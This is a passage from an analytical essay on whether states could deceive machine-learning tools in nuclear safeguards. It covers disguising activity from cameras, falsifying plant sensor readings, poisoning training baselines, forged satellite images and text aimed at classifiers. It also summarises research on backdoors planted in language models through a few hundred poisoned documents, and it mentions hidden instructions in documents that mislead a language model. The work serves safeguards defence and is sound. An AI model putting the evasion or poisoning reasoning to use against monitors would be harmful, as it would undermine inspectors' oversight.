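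The pattern also remains in the footage. If an inspector later reviews the picture, perhaps as part of a random sample, they will see both the cask and a pattern that the operator has to explain. A state using a visible pattern therefore relies on nobody looking closely at the picture for as long as the inspectorate keeps it.

### Ordinary concealment under safeguards

RAND's advice to worry more about ordinary concealment needs some adjustment for safeguards. An army that hides a vehicle under a net has succeeded if the enemy doesn't see it, but a state under safeguards has to account for its material and leave inspectors with a continuous record.

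Blocking the camera's view would defeat any detector, even one trained well against calculated patterns, but it would also leave a gap in the record. Inspectors who can't establish what happened during the gap have a reason to make an unscheduled measurement of the cask's contents. Blocking the view therefore helps the state only if inspectors fail to notice the gap or accept an innocent explanation for it.

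Making a forbidden activity look like a permitted one avoids the gap. It can also deceive a person who reviews the picture, which a pattern calculated to fool a model usually can't. If inspectors expect two cask movements in a week and the detector flags two, they may find nothing wrong even though one of the casks contains something other than what the operator declared. The detector has correctly reported the movements, and only a measurement or another kind of evidence could reveal the difference in contents.

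A pattern calculated to fool the model helps a state most when the activity would look suspicious to a person but only the model is likely to examine it. This situation becomes more common as inspectors rely more on the model. If inspectors review a random sample of unflagged events, the state again has to deceive people, and ordinary disguise becomes the better choice.

Similar reasoning applies to satellite images. The state can't choose the satellite's viewing angle, and the distance removes most fine detail. Shrestha and colleagues designed their pattern at an image scale where a two-metre pattern was about 36 pixels wide. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, so the same pattern would be less than seven pixels wide. A building has room for a much larger pattern, but analysts could also see it and compare the roof with older images.

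Sandia's researchers edited image files in their demonstration with cooling towers, so it doesn't show whether paint could have the same effect. A state could instead avoid building a recognisable tower or put an ordinary-looking structure around the sensitive equipment. Either approach would work against analysts as well as models, without requiring any knowledge of the model.

### Three facilities that changed their appearance

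For decades, states have disguised nuclear facilities to fool people. During the 1960s, American teams visited Israel's reactor at Dimona to check that its purpose was peaceful. In *The Samson Option* (1991), the journalist Seymour Hersh described how Israel built a false control room and hid the way down to an underground plutonium separation plant. The teams had not found the plant when the visits ended in 1969. Its details became public in 1986, when the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and an account of it.

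A model reviewing pictures from the visits would have had the same problem as the visitors, because the pictures would have shown a convincing control room and a plain wall. The deception depended on controlling where the visitors went. It failed when someone who had worked behind the wall described what was there.

At the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, the alterations attracted attention. IAEA inspectors first visited the workshop in March 2003, but Iran did not let them take environmental samples until August. By then, the agency reported, the premises had been considerably modified. Iran said it was turning a store into a laboratory. The samples nevertheless contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations, and Iran later acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

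New walls and floors can change how a place looks in pictures without removing every particle. The inspectors also remembered the earlier visit. A model shown only the August pictures might have correctly identified an ordinary laboratory, but a comparison with March would have revealed the renovation.

Syria's building near Dair Alzour shows how the same approach can work against overhead images. Israel bombed the building in September 2007. In 2008, American officials said that Syria had added outer walls and a roof to hide the building's resemblance to a North Korean reactor. They released photographs from inside that showed features of a reactor not visible from outside. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at the site in June 2008, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this.

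A detector that had learned to recognise reactors by their outward shape would probably have missed the Syrian building, as a human analyst might. A pattern calculated to fool the detector would have added little to the disguise. It might even have helped the analysts, because an unusual pattern on a plain building gives them a reason to look again.

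## Whether false process data and sensor readings would pass

Inspectors might use a model to analyse readings from the plant's own instruments, which an operator can falsify more easily than it can alter a building. But the readings all describe the same material moving through the same plant, so a false one may contradict the others. For this kind of evidence, the third premise depends on how many readings the state would have to falsify together, and how many of those it controls.

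### What process monitoring adds to periodic accounting

Process monitoring uses measurements such as temperatures, pressures, flow rates and tank levels, which show how a plant is running but don't directly measure its nuclear material. *The Power of Priors*, a Sandia report (Shoman and Honnold, 2022), traces interest in using it for safeguards back to at least the 1980s. Accounting for that material at a large plant requires expensive high-precision instruments, but process measurements are often fairly precise already.

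Sensor readings also give more precise timing. A material balance may show that something went missing between two inventories, but an hourly tank reading can show when the level fell. Cipiti and Shoman, also at Sandia, note that some reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, can use level readings to calculate a balance of the bulk material and compare it with the formal accounts. Level readings can't replace those accounts because they don't measure how much plutonium is in the liquid.

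Researchers at Los Alamos used machine learning to work out what a facility was doing from several streams of data. *Pattern Of Life Analysis Of A Facility Under Nuclear Safeguards* reports that combining the streams gave more accurate results than using any single one. The test covered ordinary operations at a facility normally used to train safeguards staff, and nobody was trying to mislead the model.

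### Why inspectors hesitate to use the operator's instruments

A power reactor produces far more data than inspectors see. *Anomaly Detection and Surety for Safeguards Data* (Solodov, Farley and colleagues, 2019) lists what the IAEA and the operator typically collect. The IAEA has its own radiation measurements, cameras, seals and samples. The operator records water chemistry, coolant temperatures and flows, control-rod positions, valve settings and the electric current drawn by more than 350 motors.

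Operators regard most of this as commercially confidential, and inspectors can't easily be sure that the data are reliable and haven't been tampered with. Inspectors could authenticate more of the instruments, but Goyal, Reddy and colleagues (2025) note in *Novel Approaches to Enhancing Anomaly Detection and Surety in Safeguards Data* that the expense can limit how widely they do so.

Solodov and colleagues proposed protecting confidentiality through multi-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the data. The IAEA might learn, for example, that an unusual event in its own records coincided with safety work at the plant, without seeing the operator's logs. Only the IAEA would see the result, because an operator who knew what the analysis revealed could change the plant's operations to hide it. Solodov and colleagues acknowledge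 that inspectors would still need further techniques to confirm that the data were real.

They also built a prototype distributed ledger, a shared record copied across several computers so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. It linked reports of inventory changes to camera footage and radiation readings. A ledger would preserve false readings as well as true ones, but it would prevent the state from later revising a false reading to fit evidence it hadn't expected. This is useful if inspectors choose some of their checks after the entry is made.

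### How a false reading contradicts the others

Suppose a vessel has one way in and one way out. An authenticated instrument measures C, the change in its contents over an hour. The operator's instruments measure the inflow, I, and the outflow, O. Material doesn't appear or vanish, so apart from measurement error:

C = I − O

In one hour, 30 units flow in, 30 flow out by the declared route, and someone removes another four. The operator reports 30 in and 30 out, which implies that the contents did not change, but the authenticated instrument shows that the contents fell by four.

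Whether a loss of four units would raise an alarm depends on how large the measurement errors are. If each of the three readings has an independent error with a standard deviation of one unit, the mismatch has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 units. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test used for material unaccounted for would detect the loss 75% of the time. If the errors were half as large, it would detect the loss more than 99% of the time.

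But a 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for an hourly check, because it would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Limiting them to one a month would require a much higher threshold, and the chance of detecting the loss in that hour would drop to about 25%. If the removal continued for four hours, adding up the readings would raise the chance to about 99% with an equally strict threshold. This calculation assumes that errors in the flow readings are independent from hour to hour, so it would not hold for a meter that always reads slightly low. Some researchers now test their detectors under a limit on alarms, as in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which covers both a simulator and a real plant.

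A false outflow of 34 would satisfy the equation, because the authenticated reading fixes only the difference between the operator's two readings, and many false pairs have that difference. But an outflow of 34 means that four extra units should have arrived somewhere else. If inspectors have an authenticated reading there, or eventually measure the product and waste, they will find those units missing. If they also authenticate the outflow, only one value of the inflow fits the equation.

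The benefit of authenticating an instrument therefore depends on where it is. Two authenticated readings of the same quantity protect against a faulty instrument but barely limit what the state can report about the rest of the plant. Authenticated readings where several flows meet limit its reports more. Temperature and radiation provide further checks, because a false mass may be inconsistent with the heat or radiation the material gives off.

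All these relationships hold only within measurement error, so a small enough falsification can still pass. Inspectors also need an accurate picture of how the plant works. *An ML/AI Approach to Identifying Gaps in a priori* describes a model that continuously rates how far a facility's sensor data differ from its expected behaviour, and warns that what people know about a facility isn't always correct, current and complete. A mismatch may therefore mean only that the operator replaced a pump and the inspectors' model is still based on the old one.

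### The Pacific Northwest study of concealment

In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) applied this reasoning to data with many more readings. They developed an algorithm to detect particular activities from their traces in example facility data. They then used machine learning to estimate how difficult it would be to hide those traces by falsifying readings without being detected, assuming inspectors had authenticated some of the operator's instruments.

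Any operator can falsify some data, so this is a more useful question than whether falsification is possible. An inspectorate that could afford to authenticate only ten of several hundred instruments could compare different sets of ten and choose the one that made concealment hardest. It could also decide that a plant's data was worth using only if the operator accepted authentication at certain points.

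The study's abstract doesn't report how difficult concealment was, so it supports the method but gives inspectors no figure to rely on. Any such figure could also be too optimistic, as an image model's robust accuracy can be, because a better forger might succeed where the learned one failed.

### Losses the model has not seen

Other work concerns losses that a state doesn't try to disguise. PNNL (2023) describes a model that learned normal operations from a virtual copy of a reprocessing plant. The model predicts the data at several locations, and a second step flags where the observations differ and shows which area looks most abnormal. The laboratory called the early results promising but said the technique wasn't ready for use.

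Models that learn only from normal data have a mixed record. According to Shoman and Honnold, earlier deep-learning models of this kind detected losses less well than ordinary material accounting, because measurement error hid the losses. Models that also learn from labelled examples of losses can do better than accounting, but nobody can list every loss a state might cause.

Shoman and Honnold simulated a year's operation of a generic enrichment plant, using 144 measurements that inspectors could plausibly obtain. They created three patterns of loss, each at a different location, and trained a model to classify 200-hour stretches of data as normal or abnormal. Then they tested it on patterns that were not in its training data.

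The model's F1 score combines the share of abnormal stretches that it flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. A model that flagged eight of ten abnormal stretches but also flagged eight normal ones would score 0.62.

| Losses in the training data | Score on pattern 1 (easiest) | Score on pattern 2 | Score on pattern 3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 only | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
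| Pattern 2 only | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Pattern 3 only | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Large losses at every location | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Small losses at every location | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Random losses at every location | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The first model was almost perfect at detecting the loss it was trained on but nearly useless against the other two, even though no instrument readings had been falsified. An inspectorate that tested it only on that loss would have overrated it. A state might therefore evade a model like this without falsifying anything, if its diversion didn't resemble the training examples. It would still have to get past the material accounts. Shoman and Honnold also caution that an F1 score is not a detection probability.

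The first model had learned to rely on the instruments near the loss in its training data. Training on artificial losses throughout the plant, which needn't be realistic, made it use data from more locations. The improvement was large, but the model trained on these random losses did much worse on the easiest pattern than one trained on that pattern alone, and it was less reliable on normal data.

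Even this model relied mostly on estimates of mass and made little use of temperatures and pressures. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on data in which the normal temperatures and pressures were slightly wrong, and the scores hardly changed. That helps anyone who has to train on an imperfect simulation, but it also means the models weren't doing the cross-checking that makes falsification difficult. A plant's data may contain a contradiction that the model never learned to detect, so inspectors would do better to calculate the physical balances separately than to assume the model has learned them.

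### A detector trained against a simulated diverter

Inspectors could avoid relying on the operator's instruments by measuring antineutrinos. A reactor emits about 2 × 10²⁰ of them per second for each gigawatt of heat, and shielding doesn't stop them. Their number depends on the reactor's power, and their energies depend on the mixture of uranium and plutonium undergoing fission. In theory, a detector near the reactor could reveal that someone had replaced plutonium-bearing fuel. *Uncertainty Analysis of Near-Field Antineutrino-Based Safeguards* (Dunbrack and Erickson, 2022) describes the technology as potentially tamperproof and independent. But the state would still run the reactor and choose which fuel to remove and what to replace it with.

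A classifier trained on some of these choices may not recognise others. *Evaluating Antineutrino-Based Safeguards using the RETINA System* (Dunbrack, 2023) gave early results in which a model trained on the diversion of one fuel assembly had a 2.28% probability of detecting it, compared with 1.40% for a model trained without that case. For two or three assemblies, the probability fell from less than 0.3% to less than 0.01%. All of these figures are far too low for safeguards, so the comparison mainly shows why the problem needed a different approach.

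In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-Based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, Dunbrack (2024) trained a classifier against an opponent, using two learning programs. One acted as the diverter and chose how to alter the fuel in a simulated reactor. The simulation calculated what an antineutrino detector would record, and the classifier tried to distinguish this from the record of the declared reactor. The other program acted as the inspector and adjusted how the classifier learned. Each program trained while the other stayed fixed, and a gain for one was a loss for the other, as in an inspection game.

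The diverter was meant to keep exposing the classifiers' weaknesses until few were left, but the classifiers became only "semi-robust", meaning that they could detect only some diversions. They also performed worse than statistical methods.

The behavior of the two programs may be part of the explanation. After about 100 random attempts, the diverter settled on a narrow range of plans, so the classifier would have received mostly variations of the same few plans. The inspector's program controlled the learning rate, which determines how much each mistake changes the classifier, but this had little effect on the diverter's success.

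The statistical methods also have an initial advantage. Dunbrack's software includes a chi-square test, which measures how far the data depart from what the declared reactor should produce. This test doesn't need examples of diversion, because the expected data come from the physics of the declared reactor. The software also includes a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit the declared reactor and a specified diversion. An inspector wouldn't know which diversion to specify, so this test has an advantage in a simulation that it wouldn't fully have in the field.

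The result suggests that training against a simulated opponent, like the adversarial training of image models, prepares a model only for the opponent its designers imagined. The simulated diverter could choose only from the actions Dunbrack gave it, and it preferred those that the scoring rule rewarded. A real state has other options and may value them differently. The result doesn't show that such training is useless, because the learned classifier was a perceptron, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, and Dunbrack found that models aimed at particular diversions left room for improvement.

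### Testing an instrument for tampering

Even the inspectors' own instruments may spend long periods in the inspected state's buildings. In arms control, where one country checks another's warheads, the host country may also be allowed to examine the equipment beforehand to make sure it's safe and doesn't record secrets. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to find out afterwards whether the host had altered the equipment.

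Fuzz testing originally meant giving a computer program random inputs to see whether it crashed. In the version for sensors, inspectors measure a radioactive source many times before handing over the instrument, choosing the settings at random each time. They keep the sequence of settings secret, then repeat it when they get the instrument back and compare the results. The test covers hardware and software together, so it can reveal changes that a check of the source code would miss.

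Radioactive decay is random, so two honest measurements never match exactly. Vavrek and colleagues recorded gamma rays in 1,024 energy channels and compared each pair of measurements with the formula:

χ²/ν = (1/J) × the sum over all channels of (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here J is the number of channels, and p and p′ are the counts in the same channel before and after. If the measurements differ only by chance, the result is close to 1. A much larger value means something has changed, and a much smaller one is also suspicious because the measurements agree more closely than chance should allow.

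The team tried two kinds of software tampering that altered the recorded counts. With the alarm threshold set at 2, the first kind triggered an alarm in 38 of 100 comparisons, while the untampered system triggered none in 100. With a threshold of 4, the second kind triggered an alarm in 70 of 100 comparisons. One comparison on the untampered system also triggered an alarm, possibly because the detector had only just started up.

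Even a detection rate of 38 in 100 can be useful, because inspectors need only one genuine alarm. If each comparison had an independent 38% chance of revealing the tampering, five would give a 91% chance of at least one alarm. Inspectors would need more comparisons if the tampering affected fewer of the conditions they test. If it showed up in one comparison in 100, they would need about 230 for a 90% chance of an alarm, which would take just under two hours at the 30 seconds the team allowed for each measurement. If it showed up in one in 10,000, they would need eight days. If it never showed up under the test conditions, no number of comparisons would reveal it. The team used only caesium-137 as a source and suggested that inspectors might need to test with standard samples of uranium and plutonium.

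False alarms are a practical difficulty. The detector was sensitive to temperature, so the researchers ran both sequences in the same place within a few hours. They also chose the higher threshold of 4 because the untampered system varied more in the second experiment. An instrument returned after a year in a plant might vary much more. Vavrek and colleagues suggest using detector materials that are less sensitive to their surroundings, and describe the technique as "one among many tools" for making cheating difficult or expensive.

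Inspectors may also have recorded too few measurements before handing over the instrument, and they can't collect more once the host may have tampered with it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) compares the instrument with another detector as a fallback. Differences in manufacture and wear between detectors can look like tampering, but the method still detected representative examples of it.

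Vavrek and colleagues think fuzz testing could also strengthen safeguards, where inspectors often leave equipment in locked cabinets and rely on seals and cameras to protect it. Fuzz testing would support the assumption in the vessel example that the authenticated reading is correct. Like authentication, it can't reveal what the operator has staged in front of an instrument that hasn't been tampered with.

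### Data attacks from outside and inside the plant

Several recent studies of false data in nuclear plants are about hackers. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) uses data from METL, an American test facility for liquid-metal reactor technology, to evaluate models that detect attacks. It uses 214 of the facility's 11,899 data points, chosen to preserve the relationships between temperatures, flows and pumps. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) considers false data injected into several reactor signals at once, which is closer to what a state would have to do than changing a single reading.

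We can't assume that a detection rate against hackers would hold in safeguards. A hacker who changes the data usually can't change the plant to match, so someone can still find the mismatch. An operator can change both, has years of genuine records to imitate, and can give inspectors a plausible explanation if they ask about a mismatch. Alarms for hacking are also meant to warn the operator. In safeguards, the alarm has to reach the inspectors, and at least some of the readings behind it have to come from instruments that the operator can't alter unnoticed.

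## Whether declarations, public information and training data could mislead models

A false sensor reading may contradict another reading within the hour, but a false declaration can go unchallenged for years because an analyst first has to find the evidence against it. That evidence may be one sentence in a scientific paper, a customs record or a new roof in a satellite image, and inspectorates have begun using machine-learning models to search for it. The inspected state can easily get material to these models, since it writes its own declarations, and its scientists and companies write many of the papers and web pages. For this kind of evidence, the third premise therefore depends mainly on whether the state can write something that misleads the model.

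### How models help analysts check declarations

According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, the 2024 summary from Oak Ridge, the IAEA's Open-Source Information System continuously gathers public information from the web, which analysts review, tag and annotate. They also search for scientific papers to see whether a state's research fits the nuclear activities it has declared. An ordinary search finds only papers that contain the search terms, so an analyst who searches for "centrifuge" will miss a paper that uses another word.

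To improve on this, the agency built prototypes of two models. One ranks new documents by their predicted relevance. The other assigns each document to the part of the nuclear fuel cycle it most concerns, such as mining, enrichment or reprocessing. If a state had declared no enrichment work and the second model assigned three papers from one of its universities to enrichment, an analyst would read them. The papers might be about separating isotopes for medicine, or they might give the agency a reason to question the state.

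One of the main tasks with satellite images is change detection. A model compares two images of a site taken at different times and marks the differences, and an analyst checks whether the state has declared any new buildings or roads. The result depends on the earlier image, because the model does not mark a building that appears in both.

The Oak Ridge summary also discusses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages in a library of documents and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Analysts can see which passages the model received and can correct or remove a document without retraining the model.

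The summary is a review and gives no error rates for any of these tools. The IAEA has continued to develop the tools. Schneeweiss and colleagues describe models that classify public information and detect changes in satellite images, and one that compares particles from environmental samples with a worldwide database. In its January 2026 list of priorities, the agency still asks for outside help with processing texts in many languages and tracking nuclear trade. It also plans a platform called SGLake, which would combine data from different sources.

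American laboratories have built similar tools. *NukeLM* (2021) describes a language model that sorts scientific papers by whether they relate to the fuel cycle. Its developers started from nearly two million abstracts in a US Department of Energy database and used the database's subject categories as the correct answers. The organisations that submit papers are encouraged to choose these categories themselves. They had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but if an inspectorate trained a classifier the same way on papers from a country it inspects, that country's authors would supply the answers. *ICAT* (Martindale and Stewart, 2025) presents an Oak Ridge tool that avoids this by letting subject experts build simple text filters from their own judgements.

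### False declarations and text aimed at a model

A false declaration deceives people and models in the same way. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single campaign in 1990. Nothing in the statement was implausible, so a language model would have had no more reason than a human reader to doubt it. Plutonium samples that IAEA inspectors took on site pointed to several campaigns over several years, which a closer reading of the declaration could not have revealed.

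A state could mislead a model with text that a specialist would read correctly. For example, a paper might describe enrichment work in words that were rare in a classifier's training data. The classifier might then rank the paper as irrelevant, although a centrifuge engineer would recognise the subject within a paragraph. Instructions hidden in a document can also mislead a language model that processes it.

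A state has limited reason to mislead a model about sensitive research, because it can usually stop its scientists from publishing that research. Misleading the model makes more sense for material that the state has to produce, such as a declaration, or that foreign databases have already copied.

The state could also hide a revealing document by publishing others that the model ranks higher. Suppose analysts read the 200 highest-ranked documents each week, and a revealing paper ranks 150th. If the state publishes 100 documents that rank above it, the paper drops to 250th and nobody reads it that week. As with false alarms from a camera, this requires little knowledge of the model, but analysts would probably notice the sudden increase in the country's publications.

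Experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop advised the agency to consider smaller and more transparent models for finding and classifying text. Staff can more easily work out why such a model gave a document a low score. A state might also find a simple model easier to predict, so the agency would give up some secrecy for a better chance of noticing errors.

### Generated text and images

The same workshop report warns that generative AI makes disinformation possible on an unprecedented scale, and that deepfakes can be images, videos, audio or text. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an earlier IAEA symposium, includes scientific literature among the public sources that could compromise an analysis.

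The evidence on detecting machine-written text is mixed. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on essays by non-native English speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly marked about 61% of the essays as machine-written. Newer detectors can do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no errors on passages of medium length or longer.

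Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be of limited use to safeguards analysts, who need to know whether the content is true. A researcher may use a language model to improve the English in an accurate paper, and an official can write a false report without one.

Detection is more useful for satellite images, because a generated image does not record anything on the ground. Detectors work well on images from the generator they were trained on. In *TerraDiT* (2026), a very small network trained to recognise images from a single generator scored between 93% and 99%.

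Many high scores also come from easy tests. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) note that earlier collections of fake satellite images contain blurred areas, warped features and web logos. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), a detection study with about 134,000 images, uses images from two of these collections.

In *GDD*, a larger study from the same laboratory, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026) used more convincing fakes. They assembled images from several satellite and aerial collections and from eight recent generators. They trained five detectors and tested them first on familiar material, then on images from unfamiliar generators, and finally with real images from unfamiliar collections as well.

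| Detector | Familiar generators and real images | New generators | New generators and new real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% |
| DINOv3 with a simple classifier | 99% | 85% | 82% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% |

A state that forged an image would probably not tell inspectors which generator it had used, so only the last two columns are relevant. In the hardest test, the DINOv3 detector correctly classified 93% of the real images and 72% of the fakes. If an inspectorate ran it on 2,800 genuine images, about the number the IAEA buys in a year, it would wrongly flag nearly 200. It would also miss about three in ten forged images.

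A state could hide a building by altering only part of an image. According to the Oak Ridge summary, a Swedish state agency once edited aerial photographs to cover a government headquarters with trees and fields. Arndt and colleagues tested a model that marks altered pixels. A version trained on an older image collection had an F1 score of 0.95 on that collection but only 0.27 on theirs. After training on their images, the model scored 0.80, but it still had difficulty with objects copied from elsewhere in the same image.

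Forged evidence can also contain factual errors that expose it. In 2003, the IAEA found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. The Oak Ridge summary quotes the memoir of Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head at the time, on checking outside information with "google searches and common sense". A forger today could produce better letterheads, but would still have to get details such as a minister's dates in office right.

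### When the irregularity is part of the training data

A state could also mislead a model by poisoning its training data. The simplest case is a model that learns what is normal at a facility from the facility's own history.

Suppose a plant loses an average of 10 units of material a day to waste, with a standard deviation of 1. A simple model learns the average and standard deviation from past records, then flags any day more than three standard deviations above the average. If those records are honest, the threshold is 13. If someone then starts removing four units a day and recording them as waste, the daily average rises to 14, and the model flags 84% of those days.

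If the removals were already under way when the records began, the model would learn an average of 14 and set its threshold at 17, so it would flag only 0.1% of the days with removals. If the removals then stopped, the average would fall to 10, and a model that also flagged unusually low days would flag most of the days without removals.

The removals need not happen every day to have this effect.

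| Days with removals in the training records | Threshold the model learns | Share of such days it later flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | 13.3 | 77% |
| 1 in 20 | 14.2 | 43% |
| 1 in 5 | 16.5 | 0.7% |
| Every day | 17.0 | 0.1% |

With removals on one day in five, the average rises only from 10 to 10.8, but the standard deviation nearly doubles, so the model learns to treat much larger swings as normal. Inspectors could instead use the median and the typical distance from it, which extreme values affect less. In the one-in-five case, this would raise the share of flagged days from 0.7% to about 32%. If the removals happened every day, the change would make no difference.

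A state can contaminate a baseline like this just by cheating while the plant produces the training records. It needs no skill in machine learning, and it doesn't have to calculate an input, build a substitute model or even know that inspectors plan to train a model. A scale that had always read slightly high would have the same effect without any cheating. Authentication wouldn't help, because every reading could be a true record of what the instrument measured.

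The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem either. Developers normally set aside part of the data to check the finished model. If they set aside days from the same history, those days contain the same irregularity, and the model appears to work.

This approach is risky for the state because the state has to begin before inspectors collect the data and continue without being caught. In the example, it would remove 1,460 units in a year, and all of them would have to pass as waste.

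Something similar could happen with camera footage. If an operator has always covered one kind of cask with a tarpaulin, an inspector might label those images as showing no cask. The training tool that Casado-Coscolla and colleagues describe spreads each label to similar images, so one mistake could mislabel many training examples. But inspectors assign the labels, so the state would have to fool an inspector first.

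### How much poisoned data it takes

The clearest recent measurements come from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They added to the training text a few documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, meaning that the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

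The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share when the team trained existing models further for a particular task. In another experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

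These results are most relevant to large language models that an inspectorate might obtain from outside, because developers train such models on public web text, which almost anyone can add to. The results show only that poisoning can produce fairly simple behaviour, such as gibberish or a switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not try to make a model overlook one country's enrichment work.

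The figure of 250 does not apply to small models that inspectors train. In the waste example, what the model learns depends on the share of irregular days, so ten times as many records with the same share would change nothing. Adding verified clean records would help, whereas more clean text did not protect the language models. A camera classifier might learn from only a few hundred labelled pictures, and a handful of misleading ones would then be a noticeable share. An inspectorate could measure how much harm they would do by deliberately mislabelling pictures in a test copy.

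### Keeping the training data trustworthy

Inspectors can reduce the risk of a contaminated baseline by training the model only on periods they have verified. They would measure the inventory at the beginning and end of each period, along with everything that entered or left, including waste. Suppose a period lasts 30 days and the material balance has an uncertainty (σ) of 30 units. Removals of four units a day would total 120, which the test for material unaccounted for would detect 99% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Removals of one unit a day would total 30, which the test would detect 26% of the time. A small irregularity could still enter the baseline, but the model would learn to treat much less missing material as normal than it would from unverified periods.

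A state that knew about the verified period could stop cheating until it was over. This would help the inspectors, because the model would learn from honest operation. A more serious drawback is that 30 days may not include maintenance, a change of fuel or a cold winter, so the model might raise false alarms when these occur.

Design information, which inspectors check on site, provides a baseline that doesn't depend on the plant's history. If the equipment in the waste example should lose about 10 units a day but the recorded average is 14, the difference needs explaining before anyone trains a model. Dunbrack similarly used physics to set the baseline for statistical tests for reactors. But an old plant may differ from its design for innocent reasons, and a state could use this as an excuse.

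Inspectors can check a state's declarations against evidence that the state didn't produce. For example, an exporting country's customs records may show equipment that the importing state has not declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), tips from intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable for helping the IAEA identify possible undeclared facilities. The IAEA has to check these tips too, since the forged Niger documents also came from a government.

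Using several sources protects against false claims only if the sources are independent. Suppose each of five news reports has a 30% chance of repeating a false claim. If the reporters worked separately, all five would repeat it only about 0.2% of the time. If they all copied one government press release, the chance would still be 30%. A model that counted the reports would treat the two cases alike unless it also accounted for where each report came from.

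That requires a record of provenance for every document: who published it, when and how the inspectorate obtained it, any later changes, and which models were trained on it. If a source later proves false, staff can then find the affected models and retrain them without it. American intelligence analysis already has a similar standard, traceability to underlying sources, according to Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*. Sources become harder to trace as the volume of information grows. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries. SGLake could make provenance easier to track if it keeps these records when it combines data, and much harder if it doesn't.

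Provenance is more useful for checking satellite images than declarations, since a declaration can be false even when its origin is clear. Few parties handle an image that the IAEA buys directly from a satellite company, and the inspected state isn't one of them if the company is foreign and its systems are secure. An image from an anonymous account or a rival government has no such history, so analysts would have to rely on a detector that may miss three in ten forgeries, or order their own image of the site.

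## Which other checks would expose a fooled model

Inspectors can order a second satellite image to catch a forgery without relying on the detector that examined the first. The argument's fourth premise is that no such check would expose the deception. Whether this is true depends partly on what inspectors do with the material a model doesn't flag.

### What happens to the unflagged footage

A model can rank 700 events by how interesting they look and still have the inspector review them all. A disguised cask movement might then come 650th, when the inspector is tired, but someone would still see it. Having the model set events aside instead accounts for most of the time saved, but it means nobody may ever see the movement.

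In *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the Joint Research Centre says Euratom's tool identifies the periods when relevant activities may have occurred, with "full human oversight". It doesn't say whether anyone later looks at the 689 events outside those periods. Inspectors can control the outcome of a review, as the centre says they do, without opening those events.

Inspectors were leaving footage unwatched before they had learned models. *Evaluation of a Surveillance Review Software based on Automatic Image Summaries*, another Joint Research Centre publication, describes an earlier approach that detected scene changes within marked areas of the picture. A change detector ignores pictures in which nothing in the marked area changed, but nobody can describe as exactly what a learned detector will ignore.

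### Reviewing a random share of the rest

Suppose inspectors reviewed 69 of the 689 unflagged events, chosen at random. (This is an illustration and doesn't describe Euratom's practice.) They would review 80 events in total, still 89% fewer than 700. The table gives their chance of finding at least one relevant event.

| Relevant events hidden among the 689 | Reviewer always recognises one | Reviewer recognises 72% | Reviewer recognises half |
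|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 23% |
| 20 | 88% | 78% | 64% |

A 10% chance of finding a single event is poor, but the chance of finding at least one grows as events repeat. If a state hid one event in every six-month period for five years, inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten, assuming they always recognised what they saw.

The lower recognition rates come from research at Sandia. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a letter T with a centred crossbar. Without help, people answered correctly for 72% of the pictures that contained one. The researchers then added boxes to show where a model had supposedly found targets, and varied how often the boxes were right. Overall accuracy rose, even when only half the boxes were right,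 but people became worse at noticing the model's errors as the model improved. They often failed to find more than half of the targets that the model had missed.

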